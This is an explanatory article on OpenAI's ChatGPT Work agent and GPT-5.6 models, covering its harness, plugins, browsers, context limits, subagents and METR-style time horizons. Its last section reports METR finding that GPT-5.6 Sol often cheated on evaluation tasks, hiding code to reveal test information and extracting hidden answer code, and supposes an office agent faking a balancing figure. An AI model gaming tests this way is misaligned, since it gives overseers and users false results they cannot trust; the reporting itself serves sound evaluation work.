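# ChatGPT Work, the agent OpenAI launched with GPT-5.6

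## What OpenAI released in July 2026 and what it grew out of

ChatGPT Work is an agent inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A user gives it a goal, and it gathers information from the user's apps and files, works through the job step by step, and returns a document, a spreadsheet, a presentation or a small web app. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, the same day it made its GPT-5.6 language models generally available.

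*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests, among other uses, having ChatGPT Work update the agenda for a weekly team meeting. Otherwise, somebody has to read several days of messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, before each meeting. The user connects Slack to ChatGPT, describes the agenda and sets the task to repeat every week. ChatGPT Work then goes through the new messages each week and revises the agenda, and the user checks it before the meeting.

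OpenAI's larger promise is that the agent can "stay with complex projects for hours", splitting them into smaller steps and completing those on its own. On launch day, OpenAI supported this with anecdotes from early customers and its own teams. It said its finance team had cut month-end close and forecasting from days to hours, and its sales team had turned a customer conversation into a tailored proof of concept within 24 hours, a process that normally takes weeks. OpenAI did not say how it had measured either saving, and success stories picked for a launch don't show how reliably the agent works.

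On 9 July OpenAI opened the agent to every plan, including the free one, on Mac and Windows computers. On the web and on phones it started with Pro, Enterprise and Edu, the plans for heavy individual users, large organisations and universities, and promised access to Plus and Business subscribers over the next few days. People on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, could use it only on the desktop. Enterprise customers had less of a head start than the announcement suggested, because Work on the web and on phones stayed off by default in Enterprise and Edu accounts for a two-week preview, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). After that it would turn on automatically unless an administrator had opted out.

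Engadget, in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, said the whole rollout would take 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives that figure for the new models, not the agent.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. It writes its reply one token at a time, each about a word or part of a word, based on all the tokens so far. OpenAI bills developers by the token, so a job that makes the model read and write a lot costs more than a short question. On its own, a model produces only text, so it can't open a spreadsheet or send an email.

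The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies those means. It gives the model tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and another that edits a file. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model produces a final result or the harness pauses for the user's input. The harness also stores files, keeps notes from earlier work and enforces limits on what the model may access. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

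People who build agents often find the software around the model harder to get right than the model itself. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a customer, Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling, who said "The hard part of building an agent is not the model" and named the connections to other software, the memory and the user experience as the real work. The launch of ChatGPT Work supports his view to some extent, because the three products that shared a model differed mostly in the software around it. From 9 July, a Plus subscriber could use GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat, in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming.

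Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so a wrong answer does no damage until a person acts on it. A person handing a task to an agent instead describes an outcome and then judges the result of many steps, most of which nobody watched. If the agent uses last year's budget file by mistake at the second step, the error carries into everything after that. Some steps, like sending an email to a client, cannot be undone.

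So the user has to decide which accounts to open to the agent, when it must stop and ask, and how to judge the result, none of which comes up in a chat. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises users to describe the outcome they want and to add files, constraints and "review criteria". While the agent works, users can follow its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions.

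### The earlier products

Almost nothing in ChatGPT Work was new to OpenAI in July 2026. The company had spent a year releasing agents under different names, and it merged two of them into the new product.

ChatGPT Work's closest predecessor is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator, which could scroll, click and type on websites but could not do deep analysis, with deep research, which could write long reports from web sources but could not get past a login page. OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it combined the two because users kept bringing Operator questions that suited deep research better. ChatGPT agent ran on its own virtual computer, with two kinds of browser and a terminal for typing commands. It asked permission before taking actions with real consequences, such as making a purchase, and it could repeat a task on a schedule.

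That description mostly fits ChatGPT Work too, though it differs in how polished its output is and in what it can do in other apps. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that the earlier agent's slides could look "rudimentary", and that agent could use an existing spreadsheet as a template but not an existing slideshow. It could read from connected apps such as Gmail, but it could change things there only after the user logged in through its browser. ChatGPT Work also follows templates for slides, and it can act in some apps through plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software.

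OpenAI has since shut down ChatGPT agent, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs former users to ChatGPT Work. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one subscriber complained that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site asked for a login. The old agent had let the user take over the browser at that point, sign in and hand it back. This is one person's experience of an early version, but many office tasks need that function.

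Atlas, a Mac web browser with ChatGPT built in, came three months after ChatGPT agent. Its agent mode worked in the user's own browser, including on sites where the user had already logged in. This was riskier than using a separate virtual computer, and OpenAI limited what the agent could do. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said it could not run code in the browser, download files or access other apps and files on the computer. ChatGPT Work inherited the idea of a browser that the user and the agent share, and the new desktop app includes one. But with the user's permission, Work on the desktop can also use local files and other apps, which Atlas had ruled out nine months earlier.

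ChatGPT Work draws most heavily on Codex. OpenAI describes it as having Codex technology built in, and its features support that description. Codex began as a tool for software developers, whose work suits an agent well because it consists of changing files and running tests. In spring 2026, OpenAI extended Codex beyond software development. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced in April that Codex could click and type in any Mac app, and that it had gained a browser, more than 90 additional plugins and a first version of memory. Codex could also schedule work for itself and resume it later, possibly over days or weeks.

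In June, OpenAI released plugins for particular occupations, including sales and investment banking, and a way to mark one part of a document or slide and ask for a change there. OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) also introduced Sites, which builds and hosts small websites and apps. By then, about a fifth of Codex users were analysts, marketers, designers, bankers and other non-developers. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), also from OpenAI, listed reports and spreadsheets first among the things they made with it.

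These two updates had already introduced most of what the launch post of 9 July announced. Codex users had computer control, the browser, plugins, scheduled jobs and Sites by early June. The July launch added a more capable model and made these features available in ChatGPT, where an accountant who would never have opened a programming tool could use them and start a job from a phone. This made a real difference to who could use agents, though it only modestly expanded what the agents could do.

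Workspace agents are more a parallel product to ChatGPT Work than its predecessor. OpenAI introduced them for organisations on 22 April 2026 as successors to GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can customise for particular purposes. A team builds a workspace agent once for a recurring job, and everyone on the team can use it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's example was an agent that pulls figures every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and sends out the report. Workspace agents also run on Codex in OpenAI's cloud, so they keep working when users are away, and a team can require them to ask before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. ChatGPT Work has all these traits, but OpenAI did not present it as a replacement for workspace agents, and both have continued.

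ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Business and workspace agents are easy to confuse. ChatGPT Work is the agent that an individual user gives tasks to. ChatGPT Business is a subscription that a company buys for its staff, and it includes ChatGPT Work. A workspace agent is an assistant that a team has built for a fixed purpose. "Workspace" is OpenAI's term for an organisation's shared account and does not refer to ChatGPT Work. A small firm might pay for ChatGPT Business, have its office manager use ChatGPT Work for a one-off market survey, and let its sales staff share a workspace agent that sorts new enquiries.

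### One app in place of three

By the end of 2025 OpenAI had a separate chatbot (ChatGPT), programming agent (Codex) and browser (Atlas). Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared an internal "code red" and told staff to stop the product sprawl, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. Even so, in February 2026 OpenAI launched a third desktop app, for Codex, alongside ChatGPT and Atlas. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to merge the three into a single app, and OpenAI carried out most of that plan in its 9 July release.

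OpenAI built the new ChatGPT desktop app, which combines Chat, Work and Codex, on Codex. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that people who already had the Codex app only had to update it to get the new app. People with the existing ChatGPT app had to download the new one. OpenAI renamed their old app ChatGPT Classic, and its *ChatGPT macOS app release notes* (2026) said they could keep using it. Classic still receives new models and security fixes, but Work and Codex are available only in the new app.

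Many users disliked the result. TechRadar's *‘Christ almighty, this is so bad’* took its headline from the reaction. 9to5Mac reported that the Mac app had a prominent menu for switching between Work and Codex, while ordinary chat sat behind a smaller button that opened a floating window without the user's past conversations. OpenAI changed the layout on 16 July. The main switch now offers ChatGPT or Codex, and within ChatGPT the user picks Chat for quick questions or Work for whole tasks, with both kinds of conversation in one list. In a week, Work had moved from beside a programming tool to beside the chatbot, where most of its intended users would probably look for it.

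OpenAI announced on the day of the launch that it would discontinue Atlas as part of the merger. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August as the date Atlas would stop working. Users had about a month to save their bookmarks and open tabs, which would not transfer automatically.

### GPT-5.6 and its delayed release

The GPT-5.6 models behind the launch came in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, Terra is the middle one for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest, at a fifth of Sol's price per token. As 9to5Mac noted in *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*, the names refer to the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. OpenAI separates the tier name from the generation number so that it can update one tier without changing the others.

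In ChatGPT Work, Free and Go users got Terra. Subscribers on higher plans could choose among all three models and set an effort level, which governs how long the model reasons before it acts. The highest setting, ultra, runs four agents in parallel by default, and OpenAI limited it in ChatGPT Work to Pro and Enterprise users.

Free users had only Terra, and how much they lost by this depended on the task. In the results table in OpenAI's announcement, the three models score almost the same on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks from 55 fields, with Sol at 52.7%, Terra at 50.4% and Luna at 50.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Sol scored 62.6%, Terra 50.2% and Luna 45.6%. If these figures carry over to the product, the free version should come close to the paid one when drawing up a report from files, but fall well behind when the agent has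 to operate a desktop computer.

Testers disagreed on whether Sol was better than Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that several testers thought Fable was more intelligent and GPT-5.6 was more dependable for regular tasks. Dependability may matter more for an agent that is supposed to do office work for hours.

OpenAI announced these models on 26 June, two weeks before their public release, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the models and the release plans. About 20 organisations had access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They could use the models in Codex and through OpenAI's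 developer interface, but the models were not yet available in ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not state the government's reasons, but it connected the episode with an executive order on cybersecurity. It described Sol as its most capable cybersecurity model yet, better at finding and fixing software weaknesses than at carrying out whole attacks. The company complied with the request but objected to it in the same post, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Altman sounded more positive after the models were released. He told CNBC, as Axios reported, that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

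The government restricted Anthropic more heavily that month than it did OpenAI, whose wait lasted 13 days. It forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Two weeks later, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

By the start of December 2026, GPT-5.6 was no longer the main model in ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI was directing users to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Test results for GPT-5.6 therefore describe the agent as it was in the summer of 2026, and later versions may do better or worse on any given test.

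## How ChatGPT Work carries out a task

A user starts a task in ChatGPT Work by describing the result they want. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* gives the example of confirming a team dinner when the restaurant's email is in Gmail and the headcount and dietary restrictions are in Slack. Ordinary chat can also look things up in both apps through plugins, but OpenAI recommends Work when a job takes several steps and should end in something the user can review, such as a draft reply to the restaurant. OpenAI also notes that longer tasks may use more credits.

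### From a goal to a finished file

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*, a newsletter for universities, describes how a task usually runs. After the user sets the goal, Work splits the job into steps, looks for missing information and asks about it before going ahead. It then returns the files, along with open questions and any decisions a person still has to make.

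Once the plan is made, the model and the harness take turns until the files are finished. For the dinner, the model might first request a Gmail search for the restaurant's name. The search returns an email with a Thursday deadline for the final headcount, so the model requests a Slack search for that number. If two colleagues have given different numbers, the model can look for a later message or ask the user. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the sequence isn't programmed in advance. This lets the agent do tasks its developers didn't anticipate, but two runs of the same task can go differently.

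Users don't have to spell out every step. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 developer guide that the model can often infer the goal from context. It still advises people to state hard constraints, which actions need approval, what counts as success, and which ambiguities the model should stop and ask about. Without that last instruction, the model may pick one reading of an unclear request and carry on.

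OpenAI's guides describe what users see and can set in much more detail than the software behind it. They do not explain, for example, whether the harness enforces a plan that the user has accepted or only includes it in the text the model reads. In August Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product". According to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), he found so little documentation that he had the agent list its own tools. It listed 223 tools and 44 skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work.

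In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) investigated the cloud version in much the same way about three weeks after the launch, and many of the technical details below come from that investigation. The method is limited because a model can misdescribe its own setup, and OpenAI can change that setup at any time. The model is less likely to be wrong about things it can check by running a command, such as the size of a disk or the contents of a folder.

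### In the cloud or on the user's computer

On the web and on phones, Work runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts. In the desktop app, users choose whether to run each task on that computer or on their own. This choice determines most of what the agent can access.

The hosted computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from those of other users. Shlok found that a Pro subscriber's machine had eight processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk, which is comparable to a good office laptop. The agent can install software on it, write and run small programs, and keep databases. It also has internet access, according to *ChatGPT Work*, a support page from Chico State, a Californian university. Each task has its own folder, which OpenAI saves and restores when the user returns. The user can close their laptop while the task runs, but a cloud task cannot open a file that exists only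 on that laptop, so the user has to upload it first.

A local task can work directly in a folder the user has opened and in desktop apps the user has allowed. Shlok describes this mode as essentially Codex without the programming displays. OpenAI says it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs on the user's machine, so choosing local mode doesn't guarantee that a confidential file stays off OpenAI's servers.

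The division between cloud and local tasks caused confusion from the start. At launch, cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop version of Work. Willison posted OpenAI's explanation and commented that the company was trying "(unsuccessfully)" to clarify its product. Cloud tasks now sync across the web, phones and the desktop app, while local tasks stay on the computer where they began. When Shlok tested Work, he found no way to move a local task to the cloud. Anyone who wants to check on a task from another device therefore has to start it in the cloud.

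### Plugins

ChatGPT Work can use plugins for Google Drive, Outlook, Salesforce (a system for managing customer records) and many other services. OpenAI says ChatGPT chooses a plugin based on the request, and the user can also select one by typing "@" and the app's name.

A plugin can contain a connection to a service and a set of skills. The connection gives the model a list of defined operations, such as searching messages or sending an email. The skills explain how to do a particular kind of work and may include templates or small programs. OpenAI's Sales plugin, for example, has 20 skills that draw on 29 apps, by Shlok's count. He put the whole directory at more than 1,000 plugins.

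A plugin is usually a better route than a website, because the service returns the data directly and the agent doesn't have to find the right button on a page. OpenAI advises people to prefer a plugin when one can do the job. But the user may have to know that the plugin exists. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins, but when Shlok asked for flights and hotels with no travel plugin installed, Work searched the web instead. It didn't offer the Expedia plugin even after he mentioned Expedia. This was one person's early test, but it shows how a user could get a slower search and no booking without learning that a plugin was available.

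### Browsers and Computer Use

Work has three browsers for websites without a plugin. A cloud task uses the cloud browser, which runs on a separate machine from the agent's workspace. The agent can click, type and scroll in it, take screenshots, and move files between the two machines.

An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that this browser could only open public pages and that a task would stop if a site required a login. That matches the complaint from the subscriber who couldn't get past LinkedIn's login page. By the end of July, Shlok was able to sign in to Google. OpenAI now describes a sign-in form that sends the username and password to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The user stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires. If the agent gets stuck, the user can take over the browser and then hand it back.

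Some websites block automated visitors, including the cloud browser. When Shlok used it, Amazon's US site blocked it and Google Photos repeatedly timed out. Both tasks worked when he ran them locally.

Local tasks can use a browser built into the desktop app, where the user can watch and mark up pages as the agent works. They can also use the user's regular Chrome browser through an extension. In Chrome, the agent can work on sites where the user is already signed in, so it can read a company's internal dashboard or fill in a form. The extension also opens ChatGPT in a sidebar, so the user can ask about a chart on the page without copying it into a new conversation.

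Computer Use covers programs that have neither a plugin nor a website. The agent reads the screen, clicks or types, and reads the screen again to check the result. On a Mac, it needs the user's permission to record the screen and control other apps. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests using it to find the categories that are over budget in a Numbers spreadsheet. In principle, it can do most of what a person can in the apps the user has allowed. But even Sol fell well short of a perfect score on the OSWorld 2.0 computer test, so it makes sense to try a plugin first if there is one.

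The same guide describes two ways to show ChatGPT what is on a Mac without giving it control of the computer. An Appshot attaches the front window to a conversation, as a picture plus any text the app makes available. Computer History, which is off by default, records activity in apps and websites the user selects, so that ChatGPT can later find things like yesterday's planning document.

### Sites and Scheduled Tasks

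Work usually produces a file, but with Sites it can produce a web app, which the user can test inside ChatGPT, share with a team or publish at a web address. This suits material that people return to repeatedly, such as a project tracker or a dashboard. The education newsletter gives the hypothetical example of a university department's programme review that ends with a briefing document and an internal Site showing the evidence, the upcoming deadlines and who is responsible for each open question. When the source material changes, the user can ask Work to update the Site.

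ChatGPT has had scheduled tasks since January 2025. In Work, each run can also use the agent's tools, so a task can do more than send a reminder. Shlok found two kinds of scheduled task. A standalone task uses a saved prompt and opens a new conversation for each run, which is enough for a daily news briefing. The other kind resumes an existing conversation with its context, which suits jobs like watching a long-running process, where the agent needs the results of its last check. When he checked, the second kind worked only in the desktop app.

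An event can also start a task. The events OpenAI lists are new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel, and activity on a proposed code change in GitHub, a service for storing software code. The user first has to add ChatGPT to each Slack channel it should monitor. Free and Go users don't get event triggers. The desktop app can display triggers but not create or edit them.

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* describes a page that lists upcoming runs and past results, where users can edit, pause or delete a task. A task that needs only connected services can run in the cloud while the user's computer is off. If a task needs local files, the computer must be awake and the app must be running.

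### Long tasks and the context window

Everything the model uses to choose its next step must fit in its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. This includes the user's instructions, the plan, the emails and documents the agent has read, the output of its programs and its earlier requests. Confirming a dinner uses little of this space, but reading contracts for an afternoon can fill it.

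Developers who use GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's programming interface get a context window of about 1.05 million tokens. In Codex, OpenAI set the default at 372,000 tokens, then cut it within days of the July launch to 272,000, very roughly 200,000 English words. *OpenAI's Codex context cut puts enterprise AI coding workflows on notice*, an article on the software site DevOps.com, reports that the change came to light in the code of Codex CLI, the version that programmers run from a command line. OpenAI published no reason. ChatGPT Work runs on the same harness, so the cut probably affected it too, but the confirmed figures are for Codex. The limit has since gone up for newer models, and by December GPT-6.1 Sol had a default window of 500,000 tokens in both Work and Codex.

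When the context window is nearly full, the agent replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. In November 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model it had trained to work across several context windows in this way. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over "millions of tokens in a single task", including on jobs that would previously have failed when they reached the context limit.

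After compaction, the model no longer sees anything the summary leaves out. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in the DevOps.com article, warned that "every compaction risks dropping a constraint the agent already resolved". He was talking about programming, but an office task has the same problem if the user says in the first minute to leave out the Irish subsidiary and the summary three hours later omits that instruction. A smaller context window makes this more likely because compaction starts sooner and happens more often.

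A larger window would not fully solve the problem, because models also become less reliable at using details buried in a lot of other text. The DevOps.com article cites a study of 18 leading models in which accuracy fell by 30% or more for details in the middle of a long conversation. OpenAI also warns developers that a conversation may become less reliable as it fills with logs and intermediate results. The 27% cut may therefore have done less harm than its size suggests, and it should not affect short tasks. The article doesn't show how much the cut hurt long tasks, because it gives no measurements from before and after.

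Information is safer in files, because compaction doesn't change the source documents and half-finished tables in a task's folder, and the agent can open them again afterward. Less information carries over from one task to another. According to Shlok, a new task receives a short summary of recent tasks and files, and the agent can search older conversations only through a dedicated tool.

He also found that Work puts one copy of an uploaded file in the task's folder and another in the Library, ChatGPT's central file store, but doesn't sync them. If someone updates a budget in the Library and then resumes an old task that uses it, the agent still reads the old version.

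### Ultra mode and subagents

An agent can also save space in its context window by handing parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents with their own context windows. Each subagent returns only a summary to the main agent. For example, a subagent might read 300 pages of contracts and return one page of notes.

At most effort levels, Sol delegates to other agents only if the user asks it to, for example by requesting one agent per contract. In ultra mode, it can delegate on its own when it predicts a faster or better result. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* contrasts this with the Max setting, which gives the model more time on a single problem. The OpenAI employee in that article recommends starting at a low level and moving up only when necessary. Users would benefit from such advice, since Axios' *Finding your goldilocks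 GPT-5.6 model* (2026) criticized OpenAI for leaving them to work out which combination of model, reasoning level and subscription they needed.

Subagents use many tokens because each one does its own reading and uses its own tools. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that ultra mode uses roughly four times the normal number of tokens. It also reports that ultra raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done by typing commands, from 88.8% to 91.9%. That eliminates more than a quarter of the failures, which may justify the extra tokens for a difficult job, but it is weak evidence of how much ultra helps with a slide deck.

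OpenAI suggests using subagents mainly for reading, testing and summarising, because several agents editing the same material can interfere with each other. Four agents could each read one region's sales reports, but they would probably make conflicting changes to a shared presentation. As with compaction, delegation also leaves the main agent relying on summaries. If a subagent misreads a contract, the main agent receives only the mistaken summary and may not check the original. On the web, users can follow the subagents' work in a sidebar, but they cannot stop or redirect an individual subagent.

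### An illustration: explaining a month's budget variance

OpenAI advises new users to start with a job they know well, such as a month-end budget variance, the difference between planned and actual spending. It says its own finance team uses Work to find the source data, move it into a spreadsheet, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results. The example below follows those steps for a fictional company with fictional figures, and a real run could go differently.

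An analyst has to explain why June's spending missed the budget. The approved budget is in a Google Sheet, actual spending is in an accounting export on her laptop, and the reasons are scattered across Slack. She uploads the export so the task can run in the cloud, and types "@" to point Work to Google Drive. She asks for a spreadsheet and four slides that explain the variance by department. She also attaches last month's spreadsheet as an example to follow, says its formulas must not change, and tells Work to ask her before naming a cause that no document supports.

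Work proposes a plan and asks which of the two versions of the budget it found in Drive it should use. She tells it which one the board approved. Answering takes her a few seconds, and a wrong guess would have made every later figure wrong.

The agent copies the budget and the export into the task's folder. The budget for June is $1,200,000. Language models can make mistakes when adding long columns of numbers, so the model writes a short program to total the thousands of entries in the export. The program returns $1,272,000, which would mean an overspend of $72,000. But the accounting system's closing total, at the bottom of the export, is $1,258,000. The model changes the program to look for repeated entries and finds a $14,000 agency invoice that appears twice. Without the duplicate, the two totals agree and the overspend is $58,000.

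Next, Work searches Slack for explanations. The head of IT wrote in June that he had paid $40,000 for a software licence a month earlier than planned. Work finds no message explaining the remaining $18,000, all of it in marketing, so it asks the analyst, as she had instructed. She replies that the team had to book a larger venue for a trade fair. She also tells Work to show the licence separately as a timing difference, because paying early doesn't raise spending for the year and July will come in $40,000 lower.

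Work then fills in the new spreadsheet, keeping last month's formulas so that the totals update if someone corrects a figure, and lists the duplicate invoice on a separate sheet. If she wants the result as a Google Sheet, Work prompts her to choose the account and approve the action. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*, Work can create and edit spreadsheet files, but to have the agent change a workbook that is already open in Excel, the analyst would have to install an add-in and switch to Codex.

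Work makes the slides last, using numbers from the spreadsheet. She finds a chart confusing and asks for a clearer label. If she then corrects a figure in the spreadsheet by hand, she also needs to check the slides, which may still show the old one. Work returns both files with a note that someone in accounts should find out whether the company paid the agency twice.

A job of this size might well fit into one context window. For a group with 20 subsidiaries, the analyst could ask for one subagent per subsidiary. She would also benefit from having Work save her rule about timing differences in a file, so that the rule survives compaction.

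She could also schedule the task to run every month. If the accounting export stays on her laptop, the task has to run locally, with the computer on. A standalone scheduled task starts each time from the saved prompt, so she should add a line about the licence to that prompt. Otherwise the missing $40,000 may appear as a saving in the July report.

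## What it means to stay with a project for hours

OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can "stay with complex projects for hours", which describes how long the agent runs. A long running time doesn't show how big a job is or how likely the agent is to succeed at it. The month-end budget job, for example, might take an analyst most of a day and ChatGPT Work half an hour. A user with a job to hand over would rather know how often the agent succeeds at jobs of that size, which is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need.

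### Running time and the size of a task

The number of hours an agent spends on a project is a poor measure of its ability, because the task may be small or the agent may be slow. An agent that checks a slow data transfer every ten minutes from nine to five has stayed with the project for eight hours, but a person could do the same work with a few glances at a screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task in simulations and scored 65.7%, slightly more than in the July announcement. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, took only about 40 minutes per task and scored higher, at 72.6%.

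Agents can also finish large tasks very quickly. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents on software tasks that it has also timed people doing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less information.

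Doing many short tasks is also different from doing one long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. By that standard, searching 300 contracts for one clause is a short task repeated 300 times, while finding out why a company's accounts don't balance could be a long task.

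Running several agents at once also inflates the hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. That is more than 45 hours of activity a day, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work.

### The time horizon

METR combines human time and success rate in one figure, the time horizon. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For most tasks, METR gets the human time by paying professionals to do the task as fast as they can and averaging the successful attempts. The model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

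p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight, moves the same distance along the curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half.

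METR's standard estimate of Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, and this example uses an invented slope of 0.6. For a job that would take a person eight hours, log₂ 11.3 is about 3.5 and log₂ 8 is 3. Multiplying the difference, 0.5, by the slope gives 0.3, which the formula converts to a success rate of 57%. The rate would be 89% for a one-hour job and 35% for a job twice as long as the horizon.

On these numbers, a user who wanted the agent to succeed 80% of the time could give it jobs of up to about 2.3 hours, but one who needed 99% would be limited to about three and a half minutes. A steeper slope of 1 would raise those limits to 4.3 hours and 28 minutes, so a careful user can't work out what to delegate from the 50% horizon alone. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

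The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They also question METR's assumption that doubling the human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. Re-analysing METR's results for 26 models, they found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Above half an hour, where current models' horizons lie, the assumption holds up fairly well.

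The curve is also an average over many tasks, and a particular job may be nothing like the average. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third and failed on every run for another third. Someone who has to produce a monthly report would learn more from a few trial runs of that report than from any published horizon.

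### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol before its release and published the results on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model. METR used its standard suite of 228 software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, all of which a program can score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, while training a robust image model takes about four hours.

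OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version of it, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR ran Sol in a harness called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ChatGPT Work runs Sol in a different harness, so it could do better or worse than the agent METR measured.

Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a score. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result without solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol submitted intermediate work with hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run in that harness. It then calculated the horizon in three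 ways.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The two higher ones are far outside the range its tasks can cover, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A handful of results therefore determines the long end of the curve. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

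The 11.3-hour figure also has problems. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as a success. But a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make Sol look weaker than it is. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats.

The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced this suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Sol's could then be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in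 any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's score.

The 11.3-hour estimate is still the most useful of the three for someone deciding what to give the agent, because a faked result is useless to them. In an office, a model inclined to such shortcuts might make two totals agree by typing in a balancing figure. But the estimate's interval is wide. With the illustrative slope used earlier, an eight-hour job would succeed 40% of the time if the true horizon were 5 hours and 80% if it were 40.

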